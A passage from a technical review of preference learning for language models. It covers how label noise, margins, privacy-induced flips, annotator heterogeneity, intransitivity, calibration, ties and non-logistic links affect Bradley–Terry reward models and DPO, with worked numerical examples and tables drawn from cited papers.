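In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead add a separate noise term to Δ for each label and penalize its absolute size with a weight λ. With the noise term optimized, the gradient of a label's loss with respect to Δ can't exceed λ in size. If λ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a gradient of size 0.1 instead of nearly 1. Δ can still grow indefinitely for a pair whose labels all agree, because labels that match a confident prediction keep the ordinary loss. A separate pessimistic term prevents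 this if its baseline policy sometimes produces the losing response, because it adds a penalty proportional to −ln π(y|x), which becomes infinite as that response's probability approaches zero.

### Clipping and margins

Clipping each reward limits Δ more directly, and Wills and colleagues use clipped scores in their finite-sample bounds. As with clipped win rates, the model remains wrong about any pair whose true preference is more one-sided than the limit allows.

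A margin usually increases Δ instead of limiting it. A margin loss replaces −ln σ(Δ) with −ln σ(Δ − m), so the preferred response must lead by m before the loss drops to 0.69. If 80% of labels favour one response, a fixed margin of 1 raises the optimal Δ from 1.39 to 2.15. If the labels are unanimous, there is still no finite optimum. IPO's margin is different because its squared loss also penalizes overshooting the target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which becomes flat once Δ reaches the margin.

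Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, measured the effect of several margins by training Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from language models. Some versions used the score differences as margins, while others inferred margins from labels that mark which of two preferences was stronger. A separate reward model, also trained on UltraFeedback, judged the outputs against those of plain DPO.

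| Margin | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Correlation of Δ with score difference | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| From score differences | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Inferred, random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| Inferred, every preference used equally often | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

A fixed margin hardly changed the predictions, which is unsurprising because it carries no information about individual pairs. Margins that varied with the strength of preference helped more. The 80% accuracy in the last row is misleading, because it did not fall when the researchers replaced the strength labels with coin tosses. They think the accuracy came mainly from showing the model more comparisons between weak preferences.

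The judge agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts, but an independent reward model ranked the methods in the same order. Chittepu and colleagues also clipped the inferred margins to a fixed range, because without a limit the loss fluctuated and could explode.

### How random flips reduce information

If each label flips with probability q, a true preference probability p is observed as q + (1 − 2q)p. For evenly matched responses, this multiplies the Fisher information by (1 − 2q)². The loss is much larger for one-sided pairs, because most of their information comes from the rare labels that favor the weaker response, and flipped labels obscure these. At Δ = 6, about 2.5 labels in 1,000 favor the weaker response without any flips, and a 5% flip rate adds about 50 more.

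The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1, using the large-sample formula and a known flip rate.

| True Δ | No flips | 1% flips | 5% flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 420 | 490 | 630 |
| 2 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,480 | 2,230 |
| 4 | 5,700 | 9,000 | 24,500 | 50,700 |
| 6 | 40,500 | 210,000 | 1.0 million | 2.4 million |

Once flipped labels greatly outnumber genuine upsets, the required number of labels grows like e^(2Δ) instead of e^Δ. The factor of κ² in Lemma 3.1 is too pessimistic for clean labels but correct in this case.

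*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20–40% noise in real datasets, with both human and language-model annotators. It also cites a study in which a 10% increase in noise reduced DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort answers among the causes of noise. But *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts disagreement even when nobody makes a mistake. At Δ = 1, 27% of labels favor the response with the lower reward. A disagreement rate of 20–40% therefore doesn't establish that 20–40% of labels were flipped.

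Privacy protection provides a case where the flip rate is known. A label can reveal something personal about the annotator, so Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study a method called randomized response. The annotator's true label is flipped with probability

q = 1/(1 + e^ε)

before the developer sees it. This is the formula for β with ε in place of L. The privacy level ε limits what a report can reveal: no report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other. A smaller ε means more privacy and more flips, for example 27% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3.

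Using the corrected loss described above, they prove the same kind of bound as Lemma 3.1, with the main term multiplied by

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) = 1/(1 − 2q).

At ε = 1 this is 2.16, so the guarantee requires about 4.7 times as many labels. They also prove that every estimator's expected squared error is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

The error depends on privacy, dimension and sample size in the same way in both results, but the lower bound contains no κ. Like the proofs of the earlier lower bounds, this one doesn't show how much a large L increases the error.

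Their bound for the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, which builds the flips into the link as Christiano and colleagues did, applies only when ε > L. Flips must therefore be rarer than the rarest genuine upset, which at L = 6 means a flip rate below 0.25%. Even this condition seems too weak, because the loss on a single label is convex only where the difference in favour of the recorded choice exceeds −ε/2. Convexity over the whole range therefore requires ε > 2L, or a flip rate below about 0.0006% at L = 6. The corrected loss avoids this problem because it has the same curvature as the ordinary log loss at every flip rate.

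If annotators trust the developer with their true labels and only want the published weights not to reveal them, the additional error from privacy shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so it matters little in a large dataset.

### How errors spread to other pairs

Saturated predictions can also be fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine models that use two comparisons to predict a third. If people prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02, the model predicts that the odds of A against B are 99 × 1/49, or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.669.

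Now suppose two training runs learn slightly different values for A against C, while C against B stays at 0.02.

| Learned probability for A against C | Odds of A against B | Predicted probability for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 1.005 to 1 | 0.501 |
| 0.9900 | 2.02 to 1 | 0.669 |
| 0.9999 | 204 to 1 | 0.995 |

The paper prints 0.96 for the last case, but its formula gives 0.995. Changing one prediction by two percentage points moves another from a tie to near-certainty.

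The amplification is the curvature at the predicted pair divided by the curvature at the learned pair. In the middle row it is 0.221/0.0099, or about 22. With a limit L, it can't exceed κ/4, which is 101 at L = 6. Limiting the learned probabilities to 90% would reduce the maximum to 2.8. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that unbounded sensitivity isn't specific to the logistic link, since the slope of any smooth link that approaches 0 and 1 becomes very small at the ends.

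How often this matters depends on how many predictions are extreme. If the two learned probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the amplification given by the formula would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Training with DPO on unanimous pairs pushes predictions towards the sensitive region.

The example also treats two errors as equal when they differ in expected log loss. If the true probability is 0.99, predicting 0.9999 raises the expected log loss by 0.036, about 12 times as much as predicting 0.9801. Enough repeated labels for the same pair would therefore discourage the overconfident prediction, but with one label per pair, the dataset may contain no contrary label to penalize it.

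### Error bounds with and without a reward model

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with ordinary RLHF when rewards are linear in d_R features and the logarithm of the policy is linear in d_P features, apart from normalization. The comparison assumes that preferences in both datasets follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both optimization procedures find the exact optimum.

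They measure regret. Part of it comes from the KL penalty itself, and is at most τ times the divergence of the best policy from the reference. Leaving this part out, along with logarithms and small regularization terms, the bounds are of order

RLHF: Λ_R κ √(d_R/n)

DPO: Λ_P d_P/(τn),

where Λ_R and Λ_P measure coverage of the reward and policy features. Suppose both coverage factors and κ are 1, there are 10,000 labels and τ = 0.1. With 100 features of each kind, both formulas give 0.1. If the policy needs 1,000 features while the reward still needs 100, the DPO figure rises to 1.0. Nika and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model helps when the reward is simpler than the policy, which they expect to be common when people compare trajectories.

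Lowering τ reduces the KL penalty's contribution to DPO's bound but increases DPO's estimation error. Setting τ in proportion to √(d_P/n) balances the two, and DPO's bound then shrinks like √(d_P/n), the same rate in n as RLHF's.

DPO and a policy trained on a reward model fit the same log loss and produce the same policy if they use the same features, the same τ and equivalent limits on the weights, by the equivalence that Azar and colleagues prove. The different rates at a fixed τ therefore don't show that DPO learns faster. DPO's bound falls like 1/n because the KL-penalized objective is flat at its optimum, so a small reward error lowers the objective only in proportion to the error's square. The same argument applies to a policy trained on a reward model.

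DPO is still subject to saturation, even though κ does not appear in its formula. The curvature floor appears explicitly in the RLHF theorem, with L equal to twice the limit on the reward weights. DPO's loss has the same curvature, p(1 − p), so its constant must depend on how large Δ can become under the policy's weight limit.

Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that no linear function of the features can match exactly. If the best linear approximation is off by at most e, RLHF's bound gains a term of 2e that more data can't remove. DPO's extra term is at most the smaller of 2e and a multiple of τ times the divergence between the best policy in DPO's policy class and the true optimum. That term vanishes as τ shrinks if the divergence stays bounded, but a smaller τ also concentrates the true optimum more on the highest-reward responses.

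## Whether human preferences follow a logistic curve

The results so far assume that every pair of responses has a reward difference Δ and that people prefer one response to the other with probability σ(Δ). This model combines five assumptions, and data could refute each one separately.

| Assumption | What it implies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One reward scale for everyone | People agree with each other as often as they repeat their own choices | People repeat their own choices more often than they match other people's |
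| Only the difference matters | Pairs with the same Δ have the same preference probability | The order of presentation changes the probability |
| Transitivity | If most people prefer A to B and B to C, most prefer A to C | A cycle that persists with many labels |
| No ties | Every comparison has a winner | Annotators often choose "about the same" when they can |
| Logistic shape | Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons | Odds that consistently fail to multiply |

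If people prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7, the logistic link multiplies the odds to get 9.3 to 1, so it predicts that they prefer A to C with probability 0.90. The probit link predicts 0.91. Any increasing link predicts at least 0.8, the larger of the two original probabilities. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Ordinary transitivity requires only that a majority prefer A to C. An observed probability of 0.85 would rule out the logistic link but not every increasing link. A probability of 0.75 would rule out every increasing link, and with a probability of 0.4, no single ranking would match all three majority preferences.

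For predictions between −L and L, the lower bound on the loss's curvature holds even if all five assumptions fail, because the curvature doesn't depend on the labels. But the loss may no longer be smallest at anyone's true reward difference. In a model with shared weights, the variance of a label may also differ from the curvature, which would make standard errors based on Fisher information unreliable.

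### Pooling people with different rewards

Standard practice is to fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the resulting language model as reflecting the preferences of the whole population. Suppose half the annotators have a reward difference of 6 between two responses and half have a difference of 0. The first group prefers the better response with probability 0.998 and the second with probability 0.5, so the pooled probability is 0.75. A logistic model fitted to that probability gives a difference of 1.1, although the average difference is 3. A moderate pooled probability therefore doesn't show that individual differences are small.

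The β, L and curvature results still apply to the pooled probability. The curvature there is 0.19, so about 530 labels are enough to estimate the corresponding difference with a standard error of 0.1. Estimating the first group's own difference that precisely would take 40,500 labels from that group.

Pooling can also reverse a ranking. If 60% of annotators have a difference of −2 between A and B and 40% have a difference of 6, the average is 1.2 in favour of A. But A wins only 47% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks B higher. (The average has a meaning only if we can compare the strength of different people's preferences.)

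With three responses, pooling can even create a cycle. For example, three equally large groups might rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with a reward difference of 2 between adjacent responses. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the pooled group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.59. The best-fitting single reward function gives all three responses the same reward.

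Anonymous pairwise labels make it hard to detect such groups. A pooled probability of 0.75 fits both the example above and a population in which everyone has a difference of 1.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and others that identifying the distribution of preferences among different kinds of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses, rather than pairwise comparisons alone.

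### How consistent annotators are

Labels may vary because people differ from one another or because individuals change their minds. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the logistic link from differences between people alone. In their account, each annotator always makes the same choice on a given pair, and annotators' biases differ in a way that produces the logistic curve. Δ then measures how divided the population is rather than how unsure any one person is.

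Asking people to repeat their comparisons can help test whether their preferences follow a logistic curve. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons in which they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 in which they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Answering "about the same" the second time counted as a failure to repeat the preference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that annotators never change their choice.

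Agreement rates also measure curvature. Two independent labels on a pair with preference probability p agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the curvature at the true difference is p(1 − p). The average curvature of a dataset is therefore half its disagreement rate, whatever the value of L. An agreement rate of 68% gives an average curvature of 0.16, about 65 times the minimum for L = 6.

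*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a preference dataset built by people and language models together, reports the following agreement rates.

| Method of annotation | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 81% | 76% |
| Language model only | 75% | 63% |
| Combined | 93% | 84% |

If the rates for people came from independent pairs of labels, they would imply average curvatures of about 0.10 and 0.12. The same calculation doesn't work for the combined method, because its labels are based on shared information.

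Comparing how often people repeat their own choices with how often they match other people's would test whether they share one reward scale. In the example with differences of 6 and 0, people would repeat their own choice 75% of the time but match another person's only 62.5% of the time. The rates reported in the two papers come from different tasks, so they can't show whether people share a scale.

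Inconsistent annotators may bias the labels as well as add noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no settled opinion and construct an answer from the context. In two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some reversals would occur by chance where the vote was close, but mean ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A reward model fitted to all the labels would include this shift in its estimate of people's preferences.

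### Tests of transitivity

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity on the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

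For each set of three items, the test compares the probability of preferring the first to the third with the probabilities of preferring the first to the second and the second to the third. It measures how far the first probability falls below the larger of the other two. The researchers compared the average shortfall with that of simulated choices that followed a single ranking through an arbitrary increasing curve. In nearly all cases, the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

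The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Their median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrian dilemmas. The smallest violations may be artefacts, because the simulations approximate each item's reward by its average win rate, which is accurate only when rewards are fairly close together.

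Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model apart from some random answers. Their mixture model also fits human votes on the pedestrian dilemmas, with an effective number of about 2.6 rankings. But the mixture model can't explain every violation. Gemma 4 31B's choices on those dilemmas fitted a single ranking but still had an excess shortfall of 0.033. Violations also occurred for city populations, which have one correct order. If a language model has learned more about some cities than others, its choices will be more reliable for some pairs than for other pairs with the same difference in population. This violates the assumption that only the difference matters, even though no values conflict.

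The results apply directly to labels from language models, but only indirectly to human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* states that human preferences are often intransitive but gives no frequency. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, so we can't tell from the cleaned dataset how common cycles were in the original labels.

The majority votes of a small panel can form a cycle even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the population perfectly, so such a cycle isn't evidence against the model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers three or more labellers who each rank the responses at random. As the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle in their majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast. With three labellers and three responses, it is 1 in 18. The population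 is evenly split on every pair, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly by giving every response the same reward. A test of transitivity therefore needs many labels on the same pairs.

### Calibration and the range of reward differences

A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs for which it predicts 0.8, and likewise for other probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share, computed by grouping predictions into bins. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, trained models based on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. Their ECEs were below 0.1 on the benchmark RewardBench. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and its more confident predictions were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ*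 used training settings chosen to keep the ECE below 0.05 on validation data, so the results don't show how well calibrated an ordinary reward model is.

Because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, the reward difference Δ can be far off even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is below 0.1. For example, if a model predicts 0.99 where the observed share is 0.91, its Δ is 4.6 instead of 2.3.

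Even perfect calibration doesn't show that the model is correct. In the example of the three groups with a cycle, equal rewards predict 0.5 for every pair. If the test data contain each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ*'s do, the observed share is also 0.5 and the ECE is zero, although every prediction is wrong by 9 percentage points.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing annotators, corrects possible overconfidence in existing preference models by replacing the predictions in each bin with the observed preference rate. This amounts to learning a new link after training without changing the rewards.

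Direct estimates of the range of reward differences in human data are hard to find, and saturation means that single labels can't provide one. Sun and colleagues give an indirect method. If reward differences are normally distributed, their standard deviation can be calculated from the share of labels that favour the higher-reward response.

| Correct labels | Standard deviation of Δ |
|---|---|
| 67.5% | 1.0 |
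| 72.5% | 1.4 |
| 77.8% | 2.0 |
| 84.3% | 3.2 |

(The paper assigns these percentages to the variance of each response's reward, but by its own formula they belong to the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

Sun and colleagues regard error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic. An error rate of 22%, near the middle of this range, gives reward differences a standard deviation of 2. Only 0.27% of pairs then have a reward difference above 6, and the average curvature is 0.15, about 60 times the floor for L = 6. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would still contain about 270 such pairs. This calculation suggests that typical pairs are informative, but it can't establish L, because the largest difference depends on the assumed tail of the distribution.

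### When the order of rewards is enough

If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward function that ranks the responses correctly selects the same one, even if all the differences between rewards are wrong. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict preference probabilities accurately.

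Their alternative to Bradley–Terry training is an ordinary classifier. It takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 6, 5.5 and 0, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. A wins 81% of its comparisons, B wins 69% and C wins 0.3%. The classifier's rewards preserve the order, but the gap between A and B is 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the gap between A and C is 7.2 instead of 6.

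Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the number of labels, the error rate and the way of choosing pairs. Each trained reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and an existing reward model, treated as the truth, then scored that response. Classifiers did better overall and lost less performance as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

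The labels in these runs came from a simulated annotator, which chose between two responses with a probability logistic in the difference between their scores from an existing reward model. Bradley–Terry was therefore the correct model of the choices by construction, yet classifiers often selected better responses than Bradley–Terry reward models did. The experiment shows that training with the correct choice model doesn't always give the best results, but it can't show whether people's choices are logistic.

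The theoretical guarantee is also narrow, because it requires the learned ranking to agree with more than 85% of the labels, which is impossible if 22% of the labels contradict the true ranking. For an error parameter of 0.05, its stronger form requires annotators to choose correctly at least 97.3% of the time on almost all pairs, which under the logistic link means reward differences of at least 3.6.

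In the same simulations, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing two responses to the same prompt, especially when the two same-prompt responses were similar in quality. But under the paper's theory, pairs with fairly close rewards are better because they keep the log-odds from becoming extreme. The two findings can both hold, since pairs of nearly identical responses are also uninformative. The simulated annotator's scores were comparable across prompts, but people may find it hard to judge whether a poem is better than a program.

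Reward differences need to be correct in the third stage of RLHF, because the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by e^(r/τ). Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, τ is 1 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy then produces the responses with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 6, their order is correct, but the best response gets a probability of 0.99. Tripling τ would restore the odds between the best and worst responses, but the middle response would have a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.24.

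Comparing policies by their average reward over prompts also depends on the differences between rewards. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 1. The first has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Taking the square root of every reward preserves all the rankings but changes the averages to 0.87 and 1, so the second policy now has the higher average. A guarantee about order therefore can't replace the earlier bounds on regret, which concern average rewards.

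Annotators can provide some information about the size of a difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a human-labelled dataset, trains its reward models with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss that gives more weight to stronger stated preferences. It cites earlier work in which this loss outperformed both the ordinary loss and one with a margin. But the weights change what the model estimates. If four people slightly prefer one response and a fifth person's preference for the other gets three times the weight, the fitted Δ falls from 1.39 to 0.29.

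### Learning the link from data

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the assumption that choices depend on a reward difference but lets the link be any increasing curve from 0 to 1. Reward differences must add up along a chain, so the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. This limits how far a change in the link can compensate for a change in the rewards.

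If people prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8 and A to C with probability 0.9, the logistic link can't fit their preferences, because it requires 0.94 for A against C. A model that leaves the link unspecified can fit them by assigning 0.8 to a reward difference of 1 and 0.9 to a difference of 2. It must then also predict 0.9 between the first and last responses in every other chain of two comparisons at 0.8. With at least three responses to a prompt and enough variety in the comparisons, such constraints determine the rewards up to a baseline and a scale. Knowing the rewards to that extent is enough to find the best policy within a fixed KL budget, because Kallus sets the penalty strength afterwards to match the budget.

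He proposes three ways to train the policy directly:

- Fit the best increasing link for each candidate policy.
- Estimate the link by smoothing the labels over pairs with similar predicted differences.
- Compare pairs with other pairs, so that a predicted difference is larger where the label is more likely to favour that response.

The first method converges to the best policy, but without a proven rate. The other two have proven rates, which are close to 1/√n for simple classes of policies. However, the practical version of the third method replaces the exact objective with a logistic approximation.

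In simulations with 1,000 labelled pairs, Kallus gradually changed the link from a logistic curve to one with a flat stretch in the middle. All the methods did well with the logistic link. DPO did worse as the link became less logistic, while the second method did best throughout. A small test with Qwen3-0.6B and simulated labels gave a similar but noisier pattern. These experiments show that using the wrong link can worsen results, but because neither used human choices, they don't show that people's link is non-logistic.

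Without the logistic link, the results on L and curvature hold only in a general form. The theorems that give rates still assume that predicted differences are bounded and that the link's slope stays above some positive number, but these are now separate assumptions. The formula 1/(2 + e^L + e^(−L)) and the rule that closely matched pairs are the most informative are specific to the logistic link. With the flattest link in the simulations, the slope at Δ = 0 is about 1/100 of its value under the logistic link Kallus started from, so labels on closely matched pairs give almost no information.

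### Ties and incomparable pairs

Annotators may choose "about the same" because the responses are equally good or because each is better in a different way. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) label these cases separately, as indifference and incomparability.

If there is only one objective and no incomparable label, their model gives a win for the first response, a win for the second and a tie probabilities proportional to

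e^(Δ/2), e^(−Δ/2) and c,

where c sets how common ties are. Among the comparisons that aren't ties, the first response wins with probability e^(Δ/2)/(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)) = σ(Δ). A developer who discards ties can therefore use the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, and the formulas for β, L and the curvature floor still apply to the remaining labels.

With c = 1, a third of evenly matched comparisons are ties, and keeping them lowers the curvature per comparison from 0.25 to 0.17. At Δ = 6, keeping the ties raises it from 0.0025 to 0.0135, because ties are about 20 times as common as upsets and are also evidence that the difference isn't larger. For large L, the curvature floor in this model shrinks like e^(−L/2) instead of e^(−L). The gain depends on how quickly ties become rare as Δ grows. In a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, a tie occurs when two impressions differ by less than a threshold. Ties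 then become rare as quickly as upsets, and the floor still shrinks like e^(−L).

With two or more objectives, the lower bound on curvature no longer holds. If annotators judge driving by speed and safety, the label "incomparable" fits best when one trajectory is much faster and the other much safer, and it fits equally well if the two swap places. Halfway between these cases, the trajectories are equal on both objectives and indifference should be more likely. The loss for an "incomparable" label therefore tends to have a hump between two low regions, which a convex function can't have. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss for every label. Their error bound includes a term caused by non-convexity that doesn't vanish with more data.

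### Preferences without a reward

A general preference model takes both responses as input and predicts the preference probability directly. It can represent the cycle in the example of the three groups. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that no model that ranks responses by a single score can do this. But the number of predictions needed to rank K candidates grows like K². For 64 candidates, the model must evaluate 2,016 pairs instead of computing 64 rewards.

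A cycle also leaves no best response, so the training objective has to change. One option is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy produces A, B and C equally often. The result of IPO instead depends on the fixed comparison policy it is trained to beat. IPO favours A if that policy usually produces B, but C if it usually produces A. Wei and colleagues extend IPO to problems with a constraint, where the policy should win comparisons of quality without losing comparisons of cost or safety too often. They prove guarantees for this method without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

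L has no meaning without a reward. We can still place a limit β on preference probabilities, but we don't need one to learn them. The squared loss (p − z)² has a second derivative of 2 at every p, and 2,500 labels on a pair give a standard error of at most 0.01 whatever the true probability. The factor κ doesn't appear because probability errors aren't converted into reward errors.

Without a shared reward scale, the model has more to estimate. Fifty responses have 1,225 pairwise preference probabilities but only 49 independent reward differences. A neural network can share information between similar pairs, but comparisons of A with B and of B with C no longer determine the preference between A and C.
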